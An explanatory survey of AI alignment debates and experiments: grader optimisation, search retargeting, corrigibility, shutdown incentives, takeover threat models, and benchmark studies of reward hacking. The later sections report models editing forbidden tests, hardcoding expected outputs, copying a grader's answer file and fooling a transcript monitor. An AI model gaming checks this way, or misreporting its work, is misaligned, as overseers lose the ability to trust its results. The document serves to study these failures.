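Alex Turner traces much of the danger to systems that aim for a high rating. He contrasts a boy who cares only about his mother's verdict with one who cares about working hard. Before school, the second boy's friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays he will daydream about it in maths, so he brings up a homework problem and walks away. He evaluates his plans, but his aim is to work hard rather than to rate his plans highly. He has no reason to fool himself into thinking he worked hard, because that would get no work done.

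Turner defines a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Someone who values sweets has thousands of small habits, such as planning to buy some when hungry, and would still value sweets after losing a few of those habits. A grader, by contrast, has to be right about the highest-scoring plan that the planner can imagine. Turner therefore claims that values can steer a search without having to withstand it. An AI that valued diamonds could foresee that imagining a very persuasive hostile mind might fool it and lead it to make fewer diamonds, so it would think about better ways to make diamonds instead. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

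Shah agreed that a planner might trick its grader, but did not think Turner's alternative avoided the underlying problem. If an AI achieves impressive results, some process must have selected its plans very strongly. If training gives the AI slightly wrong values, those values will determine which plans are selected. The mother might end up with a boy who values difficult work for its own sake and takes harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Someone trying to make an AI value diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, or the AI might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and later cover the universe in quartz. Reflection wouldn't prevent this, because covering the universe in quartz wouldn't be a mistake by the AI's own values.

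Turner replied that imperfect values need not lead to disaster, since losing one habit changes what an agent does only in some situations. Shah agreed that values don't have to be perfect, but thought graders don't have to be either, because a grader might be good enough that the planner it faces can't exploit its remaining errors. He also expected most AI systems in the near future to have direct goals like the second boy's, and thought better methods of judging plans were a way to give them the right ones.

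Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that Turner's objections really applied to simple, unchanging graders that face a huge range of plans. A grader that compares each plan with a billion stored patterns could lose a few of them without much harm, and it could also mark a plan down for seeming underhand. Byrnes saw the same gap in both designs, because the grader's idea of a diamond may differ from the programmer's in one, and the AI's idea may differ from the programmer's in the other. The AI would treat a plan as a clever new way to make diamonds even if the programmer would call it a loophole. Turner's account makes this conflict harder to see because it leaves out the programmer. After the two talked, Turner blamed the disagreement on his own unclear writing. He said that he objects to systems in which the planner mainly or only tries to raise a grader's output.

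A planner that considers only ordinary plans is less likely to be misled by errors in its own judgement than one that searches for the plan it would rate highest. Suppose one plan in a million would fool the planner. If it considers a hundred ordinary plans per task, it will come across such a plan about once in 10,000 tasks, but a planner that seeks the highest possible rating will look for one. Turner's rough program for a planner that values diamonds still involves some selection. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, accepts one that increases the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. Each round also favours changes whose benefits the planner overestimates. The safety of the final plan therefore depends on the number of rounds and on whether the planner detects when its predictions become unreliable.

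### Retargeting the search

If training produces a capable planner with the wrong values, it might be possible to replace the values without retraining the planner. Wentworth calls his proposal for this "retarget the search". He expects trained networks to contain a general search process that can work towards many targets, as a navigation system can plan a route to any address. Researchers would find where the network stores its target, and find its internal concept of what people want. They would then make that concept the target, leaving the network's planning ability unchanged.

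For this to work, several things have to be true:

- The network must use a general search that accepts different targets, and not just a large collection of specialised habits. (Some small networks do learn to plan, but this doesn't show that anyone could swap their targets.)
- Its target must be separate enough from everything else for people to find and change it.
- The network's ways of coming up with candidate plans must also suit the new target.
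- The change must affect the overall task while leaving the search free to set its own subgoals.
- The network must have a concept of what people want that researchers can recognise, and that stays accurate when a strong search uses it to choose plans.

Shah thinks the first condition probably won't hold in the systems that matter. A network that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of its skill lies in generating good candidates, and that skill may be specific to the old target. He and Wentworth discussed a standard route-finding method called A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which paths to explore first. If someone changes the destination but not the estimate, the program will waste effort on paths towards the old destination. Wentworth replied that a program can produce a suitable estimate for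 any destination by ignoring some of the obstacles. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful estimate for any two points.

Wentworth also argued that people have a search of this kind. For example, over a couple of years, one man's job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party and getting books to other countries by Christmas. Wentworth thought that, with good enough tools, someone could permanently set a person's search to a single target. That person would be very unlike a normal human, because people mostly act out of habit and seldom use their full ability to search. Shah did not expect this to work on a human brain.

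Shah also asked what researchers should change if the search is a tool that the rest of the network uses for one subgoal after another. Wentworth answered that they should change only the outermost use, which sets the overall task. Shah accepted that a network could work this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did, but he expected real networks to be more specialised. He prefers methods that remain useful when people can read only fragments of a network. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one could point out that the other was thinking about making a pathogen, even if nobody could locate the other's target.

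Wentworth acknowledges that choosing the right target would still be hard. If the target is the network's own concept of what people want, that concept acts as a grader, so Turner's objection to maximising a grader's output applies.

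## Arguments that no safe method exists

Retargeting a search still leaves the problem of grading, and quantilizing still leaves the choice of a base distribution. Some researchers suspect that every design will leave a similar problem, because the difficulty lies in the tasks people want done rather than in any one method of doing them.

### Getting round obstacles, including people

Soares set out the reasoning in notes on the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Suppose a plan for becoming rich and famous by founding a technology company works almost every time anyone follows it. The competitors and the bad luck differ each time, so the plan must contain general methods for noticing and overcoming obstacles, such as finding and exploiting a rival's weak points. Those methods make the plan alarming regardless of who or what wrote it.

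Soares compares such a plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target. The laser needs ways to refocus its beam in fog and to redirect it when it meets a mirror. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam with fog, and changing its goal is like putting a mirror in the way. The developers want a plan that corrects for every kind of interference except their own. Soares thinks somebody with enough mastery could build this, just as they could build a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. But he doesn't expect the exception to appear by itself, because ordinary training favours plans whose parts all work towards one end, much as it favours true beliefs.

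Scientific research is the usual example of work that needs this kind of plan. Nobody can list the steps to a cure for cancer in advance, so developers have to specify the task by its result. The work would take a large team years and keep running into new problems. An AI that gives up at each one won't finish, so the AI has to set its own subgoals. If it needs to know more about boron chemistry, it could read a journal article or take over more computers for its calculations, and nobody knows how to train a strong researcher that will only ever do the first. The AI also learns as it works, so it will face choices unlike any in its training, and many different goals would have produced the same behaviour in training.

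Mathematics is a counterexample to the broadest version of this argument. One reader of the argument about research pointed out that AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis and that, as far as anyone can tell, the systems involved behaved well and attempted nothing like a takeover. Ngo included that problem in his list of tasks in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* because he doubted that solving it required a dangerous system. The proof shows that difficulty alone doesn't make a search dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence about laboratory science, where the AI has to deal with suppliers, equipment and people.

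*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a research goal that they and others proposed in 2014. They wanted "corrigible" AI, which would reliably help its programmers correct it even when it was very capable and not yet perfectly aligned. This is hard to write as an objective. Suppose, for example, that finishing a job is worth 10 to an agent.

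- If being shut down is worth less than 10, the agent has a reason to prevent it.
- If it is worth more, the agent has a reason to provoke people into shutting it down.
- If the designers always set it equal to whatever the agent would have gained by carrying on, the agent has no reason to do either. But it also stops minding what happens if someone presses the button. It would accept a bet that wins a dollar if nobody presses it and loses a million if somebody does, because the adjustment cancels the loss.

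Soares described failures of this sort in the exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky. MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict between accepting correction and planning effectively was only superficial, but Soares reported that it had failed.

Shah objected that such attempts start with an agent that has some other goal and then impose correction from outside, when the goal itself could be about working with people. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* supports this possibility by noting that people often care about how events unfold, not just how they end. Someone who wants to go to a football game, for example, wants the whole outing and would not accept a false memory of it instead. Similarly, an AI could take power now and return it much later if its goal were only for humans to end up in control, but doing so would violate a goal of keeping them in control throughout.

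Many people plan well and still accept correction. A good surgeon works around complications during an operation, but doesn't try to work around a patient's refusal of surgery. Sceptics reply that people defer because they would otherwise lose their jobs, friends or standing, and that hardly anyone has had the power to overrule everybody else. We can therefore learn a good deal from people about planners of roughly human ability who live among equals, but little about much more capable ones.

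Shah asked about helping an alien civilisation while leaving it able to correct the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares both answered that they could write such a plan but would not want to. Yudkowsky said he would do it for the Babyeaters, aliens in one of his stories who eat their children, if some outside power paid him enough. So they claim that it's very hard to produce a planner whose goals lead it to write a correctable plan, not that a strong plan has to override people. Soares calls aiming a powerful optimiser the hard part.

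It may also be possible to stop short of building very powerful planners. One reader of the debate with Ngo pointed out that people can already do useful alignment research, although they can't stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, so there should be a range of ability where an AI does this research better than people but can't yet reshape the world. That range may be so narrow that AI passes through it very quickly. Safety measures such as quantilizing also make an AI somewhat less capable, so a careless developer's AI might become dangerous before a careful developer's AI becomes useful.

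*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a similar view of the argument in the 2025 book. It argues that people don't need to give an AI long-term goals that would stay safe under extreme optimisation, especially when the AI has only intermediate ability and its job is to help make later systems safe.

Yudkowsky thinks any AI able to make a real difference to alignment would already be dangerous because of the work it was doing. If someone suggests a weaker kind of help, he asks why people don't start doing that work now. He told Shah that if help with literature reviews were enough to save the world, it would make sense to spend $50 million on human reviewers today. This test is fair for literature reviews but less so for Shah's other proposals, such as having an AI examine and name each part of a large neural network, because that job may be too big for people at any price.

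### Bans and the plans they miss

If designers forbid a search's highest-scoring plan because it is terrible, the search will probably choose a similar plan that the ban doesn't cover, since whatever made the first plan score well still applies to similar ones. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. A system that has to make paperclips without displeasing anyone might inject everyone with a drug that makes them content. If the designers ban injections, it might use a gas. Yudkowsky's example, in the discussion with Shah, is a system that is penalised for large effects on the world and sends out tiny machines to stop people from seeing what it has done.

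A complete ban would have to separate every conceivable plan that people would accept from every one they wouldn't. It therefore seems to need as much information as human values contain, as does a safe wish to the Outcome Pump. Anyone who could write such a ban could use the same information to specify the objective, which would make the ban mostly unnecessary.

But a ban can exclude many harmless plans along with the harmful ones, as long as it leaves enough to do the job. For example, designers could ask for at most a million paperclips, made within a year for under $10,000, without causing anyone's death. The time limit rules out decades of quiet preparation, and the clause about deaths rules out self-copying machines that nobody can turn off. Taking over the world also involves steps that making paperclips does not, such as defeating armies, so constraints can make a takeover far harder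 while barely affecting paperclip production.

The constraints should be judged by whether any harmful plan they leave scores higher than the best harmless one, not by how many harmful plans they remove, because a search has to find only one. Suppose the factory has a 99.9% chance of filling the order. A takeover could improve on this only by removing the remaining 0.1% risk, so its own chance of breaking a constraint would have to be below 0.1%. But if forcible confinement killed just one person in a million, confining eight billion people would kill 8,000. The takeover is therefore a far worse choice, even for a system able to carry it out. Reaching this result doesn't require anyone to write down everything that people value.

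That refutes the claim that only a complete ban could work, but such constraints are harder to put into practice. About 60 million people die every year, so the designers must define which deaths count as caused by the system. A definition that includes any contribution to a death would stop the system from sending out a delivery lorry, because doing so slightly raises the risk of a fatal accident. If only direct causes count, the search can still return plans that kill people indirectly.

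Training must also make the system care about the constraint. An AI that learned a prohibition separately from its goals might treat it as something to overcome, as a diver holding their breath treats the urge to inhale. Finally, tight limits hinder the most ambitious tasks most. A system with one year and $10,000 can't carry out a ten-year research programme, although developers can sometimes divide a large project into smaller ones.

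### Moving the danger elsewhere

During the discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky, Ngo recalled Yudkowsky's view that most alignment proposals move the dangerous planning to "a less visible place", and said he mostly agreed. On this view, relying on human approval moves the problem into whatever wins approval, an assistance game moves it into the assumption about how people's wants relate to their actions, and a quantilizer moves it into the base distribution.

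The general argument is that hard tasks require strong selection. If one candidate plan in a trillion works, some part of the system has to supply about 40 bits of selection to find it. A design that seems to avoid strong selection either can't do the task or does the selecting in a part its designers haven't examined.

Shah accepts that the selection has to happen somewhere, but he doesn't regard this as damning because he wants to aim the selection at good ends, not eliminate it. Moving the selection can also make it much easier to safeguard. For instance, when an AI searches for formal proofs, people only have to trust a small proof checker instead of an enormous network.

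Yudkowsky also worries that developers will remove the symptoms of a problem and think they have solved it. In a scenario he described to Shah, researchers at DeepMind notice that a system has started trying to manipulate people. Every easy fix hides the warning sign without removing its cause. Even if the researchers recognise this, they can only wait while the technology becomes easier for others to build. He expects about one in twenty ideas for making networks more transparent to work, so testing 60 might produce three successes. But he doesn't think they would be enough, because developers could learn that a system plans to kill people and still not know how to build one that doesn't. Shah replied that tools for finding inputs that make a system misbehave also supply examples to train on. Training on these examples could help, but it might instead teach the system to evade the tool,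 as with Farquhar and colleagues' software scanner.

A list of failed proposals is weak evidence that nothing will work. If each of twenty proposals had an independent 5% chance of success, all twenty would fail 36% of the time.

Shah's case only requires imperfect safeguards to work until AI can help end the danger. The argument about hidden selection suggests that each safeguard fails at some level of AI ability, but doesn't show that this happens before AI becomes useful enough. Yudkowsky has a separate reason to think it does. He told Ngo that stopping others from building lethal AI would take engineering ability noticeably above the human level, because if it didn't, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do it themselves. Neither side has measured the level at which safeguards fail or the level at which AI becomes useful enough.

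### When the unsafe method gets more done

Even if a safe method exists, developers may not use it. *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* proposes that for almost any agent that achieves a goal safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. By the search's own score, this is close to a matter of arithmetic. Removing a restriction leaves every plan that was there before and adds new ones, so the best score can't go down. (If the score is wrong, the new plan may achieve less of what the developer wanted.)

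Competition makes this dangerous because one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of running the unsafe version, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Yudkowsky is therefore unimpressed by systems that are safe because they are weak. He compares them to a sponge, which is also safe but doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

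The pressure on developers to use an unsafe method depends on how much performance they lose by choosing the safe one. If the safe method achieves 99% as much, few would accept a risk of extinction, lawsuits or new regulation for the remaining 1%. Some restrictions sacrifice almost no useful performance. For example, a cap of a trillion paperclips would never constrain a manufacturer, but it removes nearly all of what a paperclip maximiser could gain by conquering the galaxy. In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo agrees that systems which pursue goals more forcefully would do the listed tasks better, but thinks less forceful systems may still do them very well. If so, training for excellent results needn't produce the more forceful kind.

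People still have a strategy despite the tradeoff. *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* recommends learning more precisely where the line between safe and unsafe systems lies. With that knowledge, developers can give up less capability to stay on the safe side, and regulators can forbid crossing the line.

### What computability rules out

Another argument for impossibility uses Rice's theorem, a result in the mathematics of computing that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns what programs do, regardless of how their code is written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Some programs are safe and others aren't, so no perfect test for safety exists.

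The proof takes a few steps:

1. Suppose a test could correctly label every program as safe or harmful.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful if P finishes and safe if P runs forever.
4. The test's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

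The proof assumes that the test must give a correct verdict on every program, so it doesn't rule out a test that may return "don't know". Programmers can guarantee that a program will finish by allowing only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, though this excludes many other programs that would also finish. Similarly, a test could approve only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. It would reject some safe programs but never approve a harmful one, provided that the definition of safety was right. A developer needs only one safe planner, and can design it from the start so that its safety can be proved.

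Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. Running a program for a million steps on a given input shows whether it prints a forbidden word in those steps. Most neural networks do a fixed amount of calculation for each word or move they produce, so the calculation is sure to finish.

The theorem matters more for a planner that writes new programs or changes its own code. No method will let it judge every candidate correctly, so it must discard those it can't prove safe, and some of those may have been the most useful. This may make the planner less useful, but it doesn't prove that safety is impossible. The theorem also doesn't address the harder problems that Dalrymple and colleagues face, defining harm and modeling the world accurately.

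### Impossible, unknown or uncompetitive

People who say that no safe method exists could mean that none is possible, that nobody knows of one, or that any safe method would lose to an unsafe one.

Yudkowsky rejects the claim that no safe method exists. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the kind of discovery it would contain to a change in how neural networks process signals. For decades most networks used a complicated S-shaped function that worked badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually found that a far simpler function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, works much better. In their debate, Ngo summarized Yudkowsky's view as the claim that no training method would produce an AI that spends nearly all its time on the task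 and very little on manipulating people. Yudkowsky corrected this to a claim about the methods people will come up with first, in the short time before somebody else destroys the world.

He means that nobody knows a method that would work on the first dangerous attempt. He says he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so the method would only have to meet a standard far below what most people would call safe. The 2025 book also limits its claim to current knowledge, predicting that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's.

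Critics of the book dispute how much is unknown. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that today's training methods may well produce systems that keep following instructions even with far more options than they had in training. Yudkowsky and Soares use birth control to illustrate how new options can lead behavior away from what training selected for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people used contraception to have fewer. The critic replies that most people still want children. This shows that a motive can partly survive new options, which would be reassuring if an AI that only partly kept following its instructions were safe enough.

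Shah agrees with most of Yudkowsky's and Soares's individual points as descriptions of what a guarantee of safety would need. He doesn't agree that people are almost certainly dead if any of these things is missing, and half-seriously suggests that the two assume the worst wherever they lack a proof. Yudkowsky answers by comparing the problem to building a rocket, where the heat and strain are enormous compared with what the materials can bear. When engineers misunderstand something, the rocket blows up rather than flying better than they expected. This is a good reason to expect a first attempt to fail when many things have to go right together. But engineers can learn from a rocket explosion, which would be impossible after an AI killed everyone.

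Shah thought his main disagreement with Yudkowsky might be over how much people can learn from weaker systems before building a superintelligence they can't control. He accepted that they get only one try with the superintelligence, but doubted that weaker systems would teach them almost nothing. He could see why somebody might expect that, since weaker systems might lack the kind of intelligence that causes the trouble, behave well only until they are strong enough to misbehave, or exist too briefly for anyone to study. Yudkowsky granted that early failures teach something. For example, when the Dartmouth project of the 1950s failed to produce strong AI in a summer, the researchers learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to solve it.

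Whether a method is competitive depends on other people's choices as well as on the technology. Developers in an unregulated race might not use a safe method that reduces a system's performance by a tenth, but the same method might become standard practice if governments required it. Such a requirement would not help, however, if no known method met it.

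## Controlled experiments on over-optimisation and learned planning

How much developers can learn from weaker systems depends partly on whether over-optimisation follows a regular pattern. They can stop optimising where the true value peaks if that point is predictable, but tests on weaker systems will be falsely reassuring if the true value collapses without warning once a system becomes capable enough. Experiments published in 2022 found examples of both patterns.

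### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

Measuring over-optimisation directly takes an enormous number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, researchers at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, a network that scores answers. This model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

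They optimised in two ways, by taking the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning. Both times the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and zero is that model's average score, the fitted curves are

best of n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

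Roughly, α reflects how much real improvement the proxy rewards, and β how fast its errors come to dominate. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. When n is 1,000, that is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats (units based on natural logarithms, each equal to 1.44 bits). The researchers chose the first curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

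The best-of-n curve declines gradually. It peaks when d is α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at 6 nats, or about 1,100 answers, losing the whole gain would take 24 nats, or about 70 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. Neither curve has a floor, so the gold score would fall without limit if the curves held at every distance, but a curve fitted over a few nats is poor evidence of what happens far beyond them.

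Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold scores that optimisation could reach. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the researchers tried only two sizes. The KL penalty raised the proxy's score for a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and that the gold judge cannot capture the gap between what people choose and what they want.

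*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. How the curve depends on the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of data but did not produce an explicit law for its effect.

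*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), the other early experiment, trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments and varied the agents' ability, mostly by changing the size of their networks. It found that performance on the true goal sometimes dropped suddenly as ability increased.

| Environment | Proxies tried | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
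|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (a video game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the true aim was to shorten commutes but the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway by slowing the others slightly. Networks above a certain size kept the car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the motorway outnumbered the stopped one, but the stopped car never finished its commute. In most of the tasks the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a check on ordinary behaviour would not have revealed a problem.

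Four of the nine proxies did no such harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also did better on the real score, which is another counterexample to the claim that strong optimisation of a wrong objective always ends badly. The researchers chose the proxies, though, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often it does. The worst the traffic agent could do was cause a jam inside a simulator. An experiment like this can show how the real score changes as optimisation gets stronger and where it drops suddenly, but it can't produce a catastrophe, because none of the available actions is catastrophic.

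### Searching harder at run time

Developers now often use best-of-n sampling on finished models, with a reward model as the grader. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose as the number of samples grew and then fell. This is stronger evidence than a gold judge's score, because the maths answers are either right or wrong.

The remedy in that work is a form of pessimism. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When it predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike anything the reward model can judge, so the method lowers that answer's score. With this penalty, accuracy kept improving as the number of samples increased. Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent relies on a similar idea and presumably has a similar drawback, since the penalty would also lower the score of a brilliant but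 unusual answer.

Another remedy is to choose less greedily. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-n, in which a setting moves the choice between an ordinary sample and the top-scoring answer, much as the fraction q does in a quantilizer. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge methods by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats another. They find that plain best-of-n can still over-optimise by this standard, and prove that a simple variant removes the problem. But a narrow loss and a disaster lower the win rate equally, so the guarantee covers typical quality and gives little assurance about rare terrible answers.

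Coding agents search over whole programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave them 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. The gap between the two pass rates measured how far the search had over-optimised for the visible tests.

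One run comes close to illustrating the argument about plan search. The task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. A tree search over candidate programs found a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later found a 2,900-line table that stored the expected output for each visible test. The search selected the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

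Tricks as blatant as that were rare. More often the agents built parts that worked separately but failed together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and the worst cases often got worse. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests of combined features, the database's gap shrank from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's grew by 25 points.

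### Tests that contradict the task

A gap between two sets of tests may come from cheating or from inability. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the two by altering tests in existing coding problems so that they contradict the written specification. If a function should return 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. No honest solution can pass, so any pass must come from cheating. The benchmark has 103 impossible versions of short programming problems and 349 of larger repairs to real software. Both sets come in two kinds, one with a single wrong expected value and one with two tests that contradict each other.

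On the larger repairs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a single wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, although it was instructed to stop and report flawed tests. On the short problems with a single wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others left the tests unedited but found other ways to pass them. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so it matched two different expected values.

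Small changes to the set-up made a large difference. These are the rates for tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions, larger repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call a human, larger repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
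| Option to stop and call a human, larger repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to call a human reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all the models, but they then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped the models from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. By contrast, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the cheating rate on the impossible repairs from 33% to 38%, and the average success rate on the ordinary ones from 80% to 83%.

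Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to read the transcripts and flag cheating. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger repairs. In one case, an agent wrote code that did the opposite of what the task required and called it "backward compatibility", and the model checking the transcript accepted the explanation.

Some newer models still cheat. In autumn 2026, Ozer and Nti gave seven models 20 small tasks of the same kind (*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 in 69%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 86% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. Yet GPT-5.6 had refused the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas, so its answers about cheating did not predict what it did in the tasks.

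The instructions were arguably ambiguous, because they told the agent to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. To test whether this mattered, Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification takes priority and that the agent should leave the bad test failing and explain why. Cheating fell to zero across all 280 attempts, so much of the earlier cheating may have been a guess about which instruction mattered more. Ambiguity doesn't explain why the agents often failed to report the conflict clearly, however. In 97% of the cheating episodes the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but only 30% of the reports explained it clearly. Kimi K3 usually explained it, while Gemini never did.

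### Whether abler models exploit graders more

There is evidence both that more capable models exploit their graders more and that they exploit them less, partly because the experiments measure different things. If they exploit them more, the theorems about disaster would apply better to real systems with every improvement in ability, whereas if they exploit them less, the problem might shrink by itself.

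Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse, with stronger models showing a smaller gap between passing the visible tests and producing a program that worked as a whole. But nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap depended on whether the whole program worked. A weak model can fail at that without exploiting anything, so the result is better evidence that strong models write better software than that they are less inclined to cheat.

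Training experiments allow a cleaner comparison, since researchers can vary a model's size and keep the rest fixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a coding environment in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to exploit its grader only 8% of the time. Three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so 45% to 50% of the time, a jump that looks like one of Pan's thresholds.

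Beyond that point, size may matter less. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that trained on medical questions, with a weak grader marking their answers. At the first check, about 39% of the marks the grader had newly awarded were undeserved. That share rose by about 25 percentage points during training at all three sizes. Even so, the answers hardly got worse on a more reliable measure, where models from the end of training scored at most 1.81% below their own best.

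Making the grader bigger does not reliably fix the problem. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of good and deliberately gamed answers. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones on most types of trick. Larger proxies were more robust in the OpenAI experiments, but those proxies shared a design and training data, whereas these eight models came from different developers.

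How developers train a model seems to matter at least as much as its size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one task, o3 had to search a large log file for certain entries, but it found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning is probably the cause of the gap, but this isn't proven.

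Thaman then made the honest route harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, including the two that had never cheated (to 1.8% and 1.2%, though neither increase is large enough to be sure of on its own). In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. The two results are consistent if models take whichever route is easier. In a complicated repair, even cheating requires understanding the code, whereas Thaman's shortcuts stayed easy as the honest work got harder. Protecting the grader's files and checking each step cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before.

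*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison. Its tasks fall into ten categories, and most contain a planted clue to an answer the agent is clearly not supposed to use. An agent that finds the clue is counted as cheating only if it then follows it.

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% |
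| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 15% |

On a matched set of tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than three newer ones from the same companies. The older models found fewer of the clues and also acted on fewer of those they found, so the newer models' greater skill at finding openings cannot fully explain the difference. Among current agents, though, the overall rate varies sevenfold, with no obvious relation to ability. The surrounding software can matter more than the model. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of episodes with its maker's own tools (leaving out one category that uses no tools) and in 97% with a general-purpose set.

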